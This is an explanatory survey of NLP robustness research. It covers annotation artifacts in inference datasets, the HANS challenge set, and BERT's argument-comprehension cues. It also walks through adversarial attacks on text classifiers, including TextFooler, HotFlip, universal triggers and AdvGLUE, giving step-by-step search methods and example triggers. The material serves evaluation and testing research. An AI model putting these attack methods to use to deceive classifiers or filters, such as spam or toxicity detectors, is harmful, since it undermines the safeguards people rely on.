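To build the inference datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They showed that the workers' habits made many of the labels predictable without the premise.

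No one can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. A classifier that learned nothing useful from the hypotheses alone could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI and about 35% on MultiNLI. A classifier given only the hypotheses scored 67.0% on SNLI, 53.9% on MultiNLI's matched test set and 52.3% on its mismatched one.

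The clues come from how workers wrote the hypotheses, as one set of SNLI items shows. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailed hypothesis, a worker replaced the details with a vaguer statement that there are "at least three people" on the dock. For the neutral one, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. For the contradiction, the worker added a "not".

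Many workers did similar things. Words such as "animal", "outdoors" and "instrument" were signs of entailment, while "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" were signs of contradiction (a sleeping person isn't doing what the premise describes). "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs. Length was also a sign of the label, as the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, but 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of this. The example about two dogs in a field, which Bowman and colleagues showed their workers, includes "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose, "to catch a stick".

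These clues are called annotation artifacts in the literature, and they are a fault in the dataset. To see whether they had affected published models, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. The "easy" part held the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and the "hard" part held the rest. They retrained three leading models and scored them on both parts:

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
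|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The researchers concluded that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The models' lower scores on the hard items show that the full test scores overstated their ability. But those items may be harder for other reasons too, and a model that ignored the premise entirely would have difficulty scoring around 70% on SNLI's hard part.

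Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, directly tested whether models given both the premise and the hypothesis ignore the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model, they point out, so its success doesn't show that a model given both will ignore the premise. They chose items that a simple model could get right from clues in the hypothesis, then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed and the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, one hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field. In the new one, she is riding it in the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

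A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept giving the old label. RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained on SNLI, gave the new label to about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items. It scored 91% on the normal test set, so the clues or the unfamiliar premises lowered its accuracy somewhat. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the label changed from neutral to entailment. A simple model that sees both sentences but mostly counts words got only 16% of the edited items right. Srikanth and Rudinger call a high hypothesis-only score a warning sign that a model might be ignoring the premise, and another test has to establish whether it is.

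Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a test that needs no hand-written edits. They replaced the premise with an unrelated one, so that a hypothesis about men being shuffled around might follow "The dog barked." A model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should then answer "neutral". Across ten datasets and four kinds of task, how often models changed their answers depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 changed its answers less often after the swap when its prompt included more worked examples, although its standard accuracy went up.

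Artifacts also appear when language models, rather than hurried online workers, write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier could still guess many labels from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

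### HANS and three tempting rules

Gururangan and colleagues noticed another pattern in SNLI. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs, but in only 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn that repeated words mean entailment, which is the shortcut that HANS tests for. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the challenge set around this rule and two narrower versions of it:

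- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, such as a clause. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

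Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these rules. Its training set has 2,158 items that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. For the constituent rule, 1,004 items support it and 58 contradict it. About half of the 261 items have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care" and "I care"), so a model could label them correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and still use the lexical overlap rule elsewhere.

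For each rule, the researchers wrote five sentence patterns where the rule gives the right label and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each pattern with 1,000 combinations of words, making 30,000 items. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, since a model might otherwise reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd.

They trained four published designs on MultiNLI, taking the code for decomposable attention and ESIM from AllenNLP. On items where the rule gives the right label, all four scored between 93% and 100%. The table gives their accuracy where the rule gives the wrong label, and random guessing would score 50%:

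| Model | MultiNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance are more informative than scores near 50%, because random guessing can't explain them. These models answered "entailment" almost every time, as the rules predict. BERT was the least consistent. It got 39% right on one kind of overlap item, in which a sentence like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". But it got none right when the subject and object were swapped.

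Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, had found the same insensitivity to word order with a different test. They took entailed SNLI hypotheses, put them into the passive and reversed the roles, so that a woman using an umbrella became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three published models scored 85% to 90% on the original SNLI test set and 1% to 5% on the reversed sentences. The models failed even though most of the reversed sentences were so silly that a classifier trained on such items could identify 96% of them from the hypothesis alone.

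People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who hadn't seen the HANS dataset averaged 97% on it. The workers' average excludes 105 people who failed simple control questions, so it may overstate how well the public would do. But the remaining 95 did about equally well whether the right label was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes didn't come from a habit of answering "entailment" whenever the words matched.

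BERT's failure seems to have come from its training data. In separate tests, BERT handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling the subject from the object. It apparently had information about who did what to whom, but MultiNLI hadn't taught it to use that information for inference. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. BERT may have partly memorised sentence patterns, but the result rules out the idea that its design couldn't represent the difference.

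The score of zero on sentences with swapped subjects and objects also depended on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training items and the random starting values of the small classifier on top. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's matched development set, but their scores on the swapped sentences ranged from 0% to 66%. Nobody could have used the benchmark scores to tell which copies would fail on the swapped sentences. It is therefore misleading to treat the failure as a fixed property of BERT's design, since a tester who had trained a different copy might have reported a much milder one.

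### BERT and the word "not"

The broadest conclusion came from a test of argument comprehension. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the reason to a conclusion. The model has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google", which would make the choice meaningless.

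One question on the test seems to require knowledge of search engines and monopolies, yet BERT's best run scored 77% on the test, only three points below untrained people. The median run scored 71%, and five of the 20 runs learned little. Niven and Kao (2019), who reported these results in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of the high score. They first looked for words that gave the answer away and found that the strongest was "not".

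They measured each cue in two ways. Its coverage is the share of items in which the word appears in one warrant but not in the other. Its productivity is the share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A program that always chose the warrant with "not", and guessed on the remaining items, would score

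$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.50 \approx 0.57$$

That is better than chance but far below 77%. On the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was just 52%, so the same strategy would barely beat chance. Popular accounts of this result are therefore wrong to say that BERT just looked for "not". BERT relied on the word less than simpler models did. If it was using cues, it was combining many weaker ones, such as "is", "do" and "cannot".

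Niven and Kao next removed parts of the items. With only the two warrants, and neither the reason nor the claim, BERT's best run still scored 71%, six points below its best score on the full items. Adding only the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding only the claim raised it by two. Because these gains add up to six points, they concluded that cues accounted for the whole 77%. This sum is weak evidence because it compares only the best runs. BERT's average score fell when either the reason or the claim was added to the warrants.

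Their last experiment is much more convincing. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other warrant correct. For the claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant in the combined test set is correct in one copy and incorrect in the other, so cues in its wording no longer help, but a model that understood how warrants bear on claims could still do well. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

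### From a wrong answer to a lack of understanding

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Readers often draw a similar conclusion from all of this research. They infer from a model's failures on certain items that it uses a shortcut, and from the shortcut that it does not understand language, but each claim has weaker evidence than the one before it.

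The claim that the models failed is secure because the items were mostly valid, people did far better on them, and the differences were too large to be noise. But as McCoy, Min and Linzen pointed out, another copy of the same model may fail much less.

The better-designed tests give good evidence that the models used shortcuts. A model using a shortcut should succeed on some items and fail on others, and the results on HANS showed both. McCoy and colleagues wrote only that the behaviour was "consistent with" the use of these rules. AddSent's evidence is a little less direct, but nearly all the wrong answers came from the sentence that word matching would favour. BiDAF learned to handle AddSent after training on similar examples, but it failed again when Jia and Liang changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the start of the passage, which suggests that it had only learned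 a new shortcut.

A dataset can contain a cue that a model doesn't use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for ten cues in MultiNLI and then checked whether BERT and RoBERTa used them. They had one language model rewrite items to remove a cue without changing the correct label, and another check the rewriting. If the tested model then gave a lower probability to the label linked to the cue, they counted the model as relying on that cue. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it makes the odds of the associated label ten times as high. Rewriting a sentence can change more than the cue, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the method does test whether a model uses a cue.

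These experiments don't support the general claim that a model that fails does not understand. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material can fail through anxiety, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that researchers readily apply this distinction to a model's successes but hardly ever to its failures. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a related point about language models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the mistake resembles poor eyesight more than poor reasoning. Comparisons with people can also be uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people in such studies may get instructions and practice questions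 while the model gets neither.

The agreement tests suggest that BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it did badly on HANS items that depended on that distinction. One could say that it understood the grammar but not the task, or that understanding grammar includes being able to use it when a task calls for it. More HANS scores wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what "understand" means. *Representation in large language models* (2025) suggests asking what the test was for. A rule that works on one dataset may be a good explanation of BERT's success there, but if the question is whether BERT understands language in general, its failures elsewhere count heavily against it.

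The safer, narrower conclusion is that the benchmark scores did not show that models had the abilities people inferred from them. A model could score 77% on argument comprehension without being able to connect a warrant to a claim, and 84% on MultiNLI while misjudging every example in which the subject and object were swapped.

Even this conclusion applies only to BERT, BiDAF and their contemporaries, and it went out of date quickly. RoBERTa appeared a few months after HANS, with much the same design as BERT but more extensive pretraining. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained both models on the same MultiNLI data, RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS and BERT scored 52%. Later models also did far better on AddSent, so anyone who cites the fall from 75.4 to 36.4 should date it to 2017.

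## How do programs search for inputs that break a model?

AddSent needed hand-written rules and paid workers, and it suited only reading comprehension. Other researchers wrote programs that need no human help and can test almost any text classifier, a model that assigns text a label such as "positive" or "entailment". Researchers call these programs attacks, even when their only purpose is testing. By 2020 there were many attacks, each with its own code, and researchers had tried them on different models and data, so it was hard to tell which worked best.

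### Four parts of an attack

To make the attacks comparable, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 of them in one free software library. They treated each attack as a search with four parts:

- a goal, such as getting any wrong label, or one particular wrong label
- a transformation, which produces changed versions of the text, for example by swapping a word for a synonym or mistyping a letter
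- constraints, which reject versions that have changed too much
- a search method, which picks the changes to try and the order to try them in

The program has to search because it can't try every possible input. If each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, the review has 51²⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁴.

The fairness of the test depends mostly on the constraints, because they are the only safeguard against changing the text's meaning. A program can't check meaning directly, so it uses rough substitutes, such as a grammar checker or a score for how similar two sentences are.

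### TextFooler: delete words, then try synonyms

In one example from the TextAttack paper, a film-review classifier based on BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When the program changed "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labelled the review negative with almost 100% confidence.

The attack that found this was TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It is a black-box method, but it does need the model's probabilities as well as its labels. It works like this:

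1. The program deletes each word in turn and runs the shortened text through the model. A word's importance is the amount by which deleting it lowers the probability of the correct label:

$$I_w = p(\text{correct label} \mid \text{full text}) - p(\text{correct label} \mid \text{text without } w)$$

If the probability of "positive" is 0.99 with "perfect" and 0.60 without it, the word scores 0.39. When deleting a word changes the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to its score.

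2. It sorts the words by importance and drops very common ones such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, it looks up the 50 nearest words in a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together. It keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and 1 means the directions are the same.)
4. It rejects candidates that are a different part of speech from the original. It also rejects those that make the whole sentence too different, according to a second model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
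5. It runs the surviving versions through the model. If any of them changes the label, the program picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on one-sentence film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. It used an average of 60 queries for each SNLI sentence pair and 1,134 for each full-length film review. The first two steps, which choose the words to replace, mattered a great deal. When Jin and colleagues chose the same proportion of words at random, BERT still got 59.2% of the SNLI items right.

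Most of the altered film reviews exploited a weakness particular to one model. A simpler model still correctly labelled 84% of the full-length reviews that BERT had mislabelled. The altered SNLI examples caused errors in other models more often, and two other models labelled only 55% to 58% of them correctly.

### HotFlip: estimate every swap at once

TextFooler reruns the model for each change it tests. HotFlip, one of the methods in the AllenNLP demos, uses the gradient to avoid most of those runs. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) first applied the method to a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them into four topics.

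The model receives each character as a row of zeros with a single 1, which marks the letter in that position. Changing the letter *a* to the letter *b* therefore means lowering one entry from 1 to 0 and raising another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for every entry, so the estimated change in the loss, *J*, is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

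Here *x*ₐ and *x*_b are the entries for the old and new letters. The program looks for changes that raise the loss, because a high loss means the model gives the correct label a low probability.

One of the articles described a South African township celebrating its centenary "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gave its correct topic, world news, a probability of 57%. Suppose the slopes at the last letter of "mood" are −0.4 for "d", 2.5 for "n", 1.9 for "P" and 0.2 for "k". (These slopes are invented.) The estimates are then:

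- "d" to "n": 2.5 − (−0.4) = 2.9
- "d" to "P": 1.9 − (−0.4) = 2.3
- "d" to "k": 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6

The first option has the highest estimate, but it produces "moon", and HotFlip rejects changes that create another real word because they are likely to alter the meaning. So the program picks "mooP". The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so it starts at about 0.56 and should rise to about 2.86, which corresponds to a 6% probability for world news. In the real experiment, "mooP" made the classifier 95% sure that the article was about science and technology.

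The formula only approximates the loss, by treating it as a straight line, so the program has to run the altered text through the model to find the actual effect. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-letter swaps. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them by running the model forwards once and backwards once, which takes far less computing than testing each swap. If one change isn't enough, it uses beam search, which keeps the ten most promising versions, recalculates the gradient for each and adds another change.

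HotFlip made the news classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten articles. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked online workers to sort articles by topic. The workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered ones, so people could usually identify the topic despite the typos.

Swapping whole words fairly was much harder. The researchers required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and to be the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words. Under those rules, they could make a film-review classifier fail on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

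The TextAttack library made it possible to compare the results of different attacks on the same model. A small film-review classifier in the library scored 77.3% without an attack, 64.6% under the word version of HotFlip, and 2.2% under TextFooler. HotFlip lowered the score far less even though it had more access to the model, probably because its constraints were stricter.

### One word that works on every input

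TextFooler and HotFlip run a new search for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues looked instead for a word or short phrase that would cause a mistake when added to any input.

Their program starts with a placeholder such as "the", adds it to a batch of examples and calculates the gradient for each one. This time the loss measures how far the model is from a chosen wrong label, so the program wants it to fall. It averages the gradients over the batch and replaces the placeholder with the word whose embedding *e*′ gives the lowest value of

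$$(e' - e) \cdot \overline{\nabla_e L}$$

where *e* is the embedding of the current word and the barred term is the average gradient. This is HotFlip's estimate written in terms of embeddings. The program then repeats the step with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

On SNLI, the researchers added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. They used the gradients of two models, ESIM and decomposable attention, and kept a version of decomposable attention with ELMo embeddings out of the search. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 89.94% to 0.55%. The table gives the accuracy of each model, in percent, with some of the most effective words:

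| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Same, with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | none | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

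The result for "nobody" isn't entirely fair, since a person might read the word as a clumsy attempt to negate the hypothesis. That explanation is less plausible for "championship".

The search had found annotation artifacts already known in SNLI. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset, and Wallace and colleagues found that they could skip the search and pick other words with a strong association. Adding one of these, "tv", cut one model's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%. The triggers did much less damage to contradictions, perhaps because the models tended to predict entailment when the two sentences shared many words, and a fixed word can't make a hypothesis more similar to every premise.

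Triggers also worked on BiDAF. When the researchers added a string of words containing "new york" to SQuAD passages, BiDAF gave "new york" as its answer to 46.7% of the questions that began with "where". The rate rose to 100% when they cut each of those questions down to the word "where". BiDAF apparently chose the answer mainly because it was a place.

A trigger is a phrase that causes a model to make errors when added to many different inputs. It is better evidence about the model than a single altered sentence because its effect holds across thousands of inputs. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive reviews cut a sentiment model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, although no reviewer would write that phrase.

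### Did the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues checked TextFooler's output with human judges. The judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI items, and mostly rated the two versions as similar. But each check used only 100 altered examples per dataset and two judges per example. The researchers also acknowledged some clear errors, such as a sentence in which a man "testify the ransom money" instead of showing it. In another case, changing "kid" to "girl" would turn an entailed hypothesis into a neutral one, so a model that changed its answer would be right.

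Morris and colleagues, who sorted the requirements for a fair change into four kinds, also tested whether attacks met them. They examined TextFooler and an older attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which uses a genetic algorithm to repeatedly combine and mutate its best attempts. They suspected that people call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words matter, so they asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4, or "agree".

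A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Errors with "a" before a plural, as in that example, rose from 20 in the original texts to 294 in the altered ones. Judges could tell TextFooler's one-sentence reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They added the grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, which they had found was roughly where people began to agree that the meaning was the same. The table shows how often each version managed to change BERT's correct answer:

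| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of TextFooler's success therefore depended on loose constraints. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in its success rate, and removing that limit alone brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%. Looser constraints also explained why TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic attack. Under the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

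These results don't prove that BERT was robust. A strict filter throws out some fair changes along with the unfair ones, and swapping synonyms is only one way to reword a sentence. Even with the strict filter, the search found real faults, such as a negative review that was classified as positive when "film" was changed to "films". But a figure like 4.0% on SNLI is a poor measure of how well BERT copes with fair rewording.

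In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people rate individual word swaps, then used probabilities to extend those ratings to whole texts. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

### What 378 people made of the examples

The largest of these human studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had more mixed results. The researchers used TextAttack to run nine attacks on models that classify reviews. They showed original and altered reviews to 378 people, who labelled each one as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it.

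People recognised 60.3% of the altered reviews as altered. They also mislabelled 28.1% of the altered reviews, which Dyrmishi and colleagues count as a failure of the attacks. But people mislabelled 11.2% of the original reviews too, so the alterations account for only about 17 percentage points of the 28.1%.

People correctly labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, close to the 88.8% for the original reviews. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. BAE and CLARE use a language model like BERT to suggest words that fit a gap in the text, but a word can fit and still mean the opposite of the original. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit in "a ___ film".

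TextFooler does much better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues, largely because the question was different. A sentence can lose much of its meaning and still be obviously positive, so TextFooler's changes may be good enough for testing only whether a sentiment classifier gets the label right. They would not be good enough for testing inference, where changing "kid" to "girl" can change the answer.

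### Does an attacker need good grammar?

Some researchers think that the changes an attacker makes to a text don't need to be hard to notice. Someone trying to get spam past a filter wants people to understand the message and may not care whether it looks odd. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* and built Advbench, a benchmark for security research whose tasks include detecting spam, disinformation and toxic comments.

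*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) also criticizes synonym attacks, because a spammer would need to know how the model works or be able to query it freely to find the right synonym. Anyone can misspell a word or run two words together, and simple changes like these sometimes reduced RoBERTa to random guessing, even though people could still read the text.

Morris and colleagues accept part of this argument. They give the example of someone sharing an illegal copy of a document with readers who know it has been altered and don't mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many attackers do need to sound natural, because a phishing email full of strange words will make its target suspicious.

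The two sides are partly answering different questions. Bad grammar doesn't matter in a test of whether a filter can be beaten, as long as readers can still understand the message. But a mistake on "a grates, lanky flick" is weak evidence about whether a model understands ordinary language. In both cases, the altered text has to keep its original meaning.

### AdvGLUE: automatic attacks with human judges

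One remedy is to let programs propose examples and have people reject the bad ones. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE). They took five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests that includes sentiment classification and inference. To these tasks they applied 14 methods, including TextFooler, misspellings, paraphrases and examples written by people.

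The automatic attacks targeted three models based on BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers kept an example only if it defeated all three, and removed word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words. Five online workers then labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the test only if at least four of them chose the original label.

This process discarded about 90% of the examples. By the paper's breakdown, 60% to 80% failed the automatic checks, mostly because they did not defeat all three models or changed too many words. Of the examples that reached the human judges, 30% to 40% failed because the judges disagreed and another 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different label. People therefore rejected roughly half or somewhat more of the examples they saw. That is a poor result for the attacks, but the paper's abstract overstates the problem by describing the whole 90% as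 examples that changed the meaning or misled people.

Misspellings survived the screening better than synonyms did. On MultiNLI, the success rate of TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, fell from 61.5% to 1.6% after the screening. The rate for TextBugger, which uses typos, fell from 69.4% to 8.9%.

The final test set has 4,978 items. These are the average scores of six models of the time on GLUE and AdvGLUE:

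| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |

The items are much fairer than raw TextFooler output, so these drops are better evidence of real weaknesses. But the drops don't show how often the models would fail on ordinary misspelled or reworded text, because the researchers kept only examples that defeated BERT and RoBERTa. BERT scored below random guessing on every task, which is unsurprising because other copies of BERT had already got most of the items wrong. Selection also affects the human scores of 85% to 92%. Wang and colleagues compared one judge's answer with the majority's on items where at least four of the five judges agreed, so a score of about 80% was almost guaranteed.

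ELECTRA's result is more informative. It had the highest GLUE score of the six models, and no copy of it was used to select the AdvGLUE examples. It still did worse on AdvGLUE than RoBERTa, even though the selection should have put RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

### Which tools are still in use?

Researchers still use most of these methods, though often on old or small models. TextAttack's documentation now includes a page, *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, that directs users to the findings on meaning and grammar. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses Advbench to evaluate a new attack that builds its examples without querying the target model. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for triggers that read like sensible English, because simple checks can easily spot strings like "zoning tapping fiennes".

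*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) applies a HotFlip-style search to GPT-2, a model from 2019. For each word or part of a word that the search replaces, the study also tries a random replacement in the same position, a useful control that many earlier studies lacked. If the random replacement did as much damage, the model would just be reacting badly to garbled text.

Testers who can't get a model's gradients or output probabilities can still use examples already made with another model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses such examples to test whether compressing large language models makes them less robust. The examples come from AdvGLUE++, a dataset built with three attacks, including TextFooler and TextBugger.

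*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on law exam questions in which BERT has replaced some of the words. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well, especially on multiple-choice questions. The study calls this an adversarial attack, but BERT chooses words that fit the context and doesn't search for those most likely to make Gemini fail. Like BAE and CLARE, this method can also change a question's meaning, and changing one word in a legal question may change the correct answer.

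## How do people write inputs that models get wrong?

Programs that swap words are usually meant to preserve a text's meaning, but they often change it. People can change the meaning on purpose, work out the new correct answer and check whether the model's answer changes too. Since 2017 researchers have organised this work in several ways, including a contest between teams and a website where anyone could try to fool a model. The resulting tests are fairer than most automatic attacks, but some contain only items that a model got wrong, and researchers disagree about what a score on such items means.

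### Build It, Break It

In 2017 the organisers of a workshop borrowed a contest format from computer security, in which "builders" submit systems and "breakers" look for their limits. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, describe its three phases:

1. Builders trained a system on supplied data and submitted its predictions for some new sentences.
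2. Breakers studied those predictions. They then took real sentences from another supplied set, wrote a slightly altered version of each, and gave the correct label for both.
3. Builders ran their systems on the pairs.

A pair of sentences "broke" a system if the system labelled one correctly and the other incorrectly. The two sentences had to be similar enough that the difference between them could explain the mistake. In one pair, a negative review describes a film as "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which makes the review positive. All six sentiment systems still labelled it negative.

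Each system broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The two breaker teams that wrote varied changes by hand scored 31.2 and 28.7, while the two that generated their changes with neural networks scored 19.3 and 7.5. (A team's score was the share of its pairs that broke a system, multiplied by that system's ordinary accuracy and averaged over the systems.)

The definition of "broken" excludes pairs where a system gets both sentences wrong, so a weaker system can break on fewer pairs. The system with the lowest F1 on the breakers' sentences, 0.457, broke on 26.0% of pairs, while a better one with an F1 of 0.490 broke on 28.6%. Ettinger and colleagues also found some of the breakers' labels questionable, and the sentences in some "minimal" pairs differed a lot. No outside builders entered a second task, on who did what to whom in a sentence. The organisers suggested accepting anonymous systems in future,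 since teams may not want to hand over work for others to break.

### Trivia writers against a quiz program

The breakers of 2017 could see a system's earlier predictions but had to guess the reasons for them. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave more help to their writers, who write questions for Quizbowl, a quiz for school and university teams. A Quizbowl question starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and a player who knows the answer can interrupt at any point.

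As people wrote questions, the screen showed them a program's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced those guesses. One writer began a question about Brahms with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the program answered correctly almost at once. The writer saw that Pohl's name appears in the Wikipedia article on Brahms and replaced it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein." The program then guessed Chopin. When the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" led the program back to Brahms, the writer translated the title into German.

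115 writers produced 1,213 questions. They aimed 807 at a retrieval program, which matches words against stored text, and 406 at a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers read 60 of them to experienced players, mixed with 60 ordinary ones. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right, compared with 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and answered the new ones earlier.

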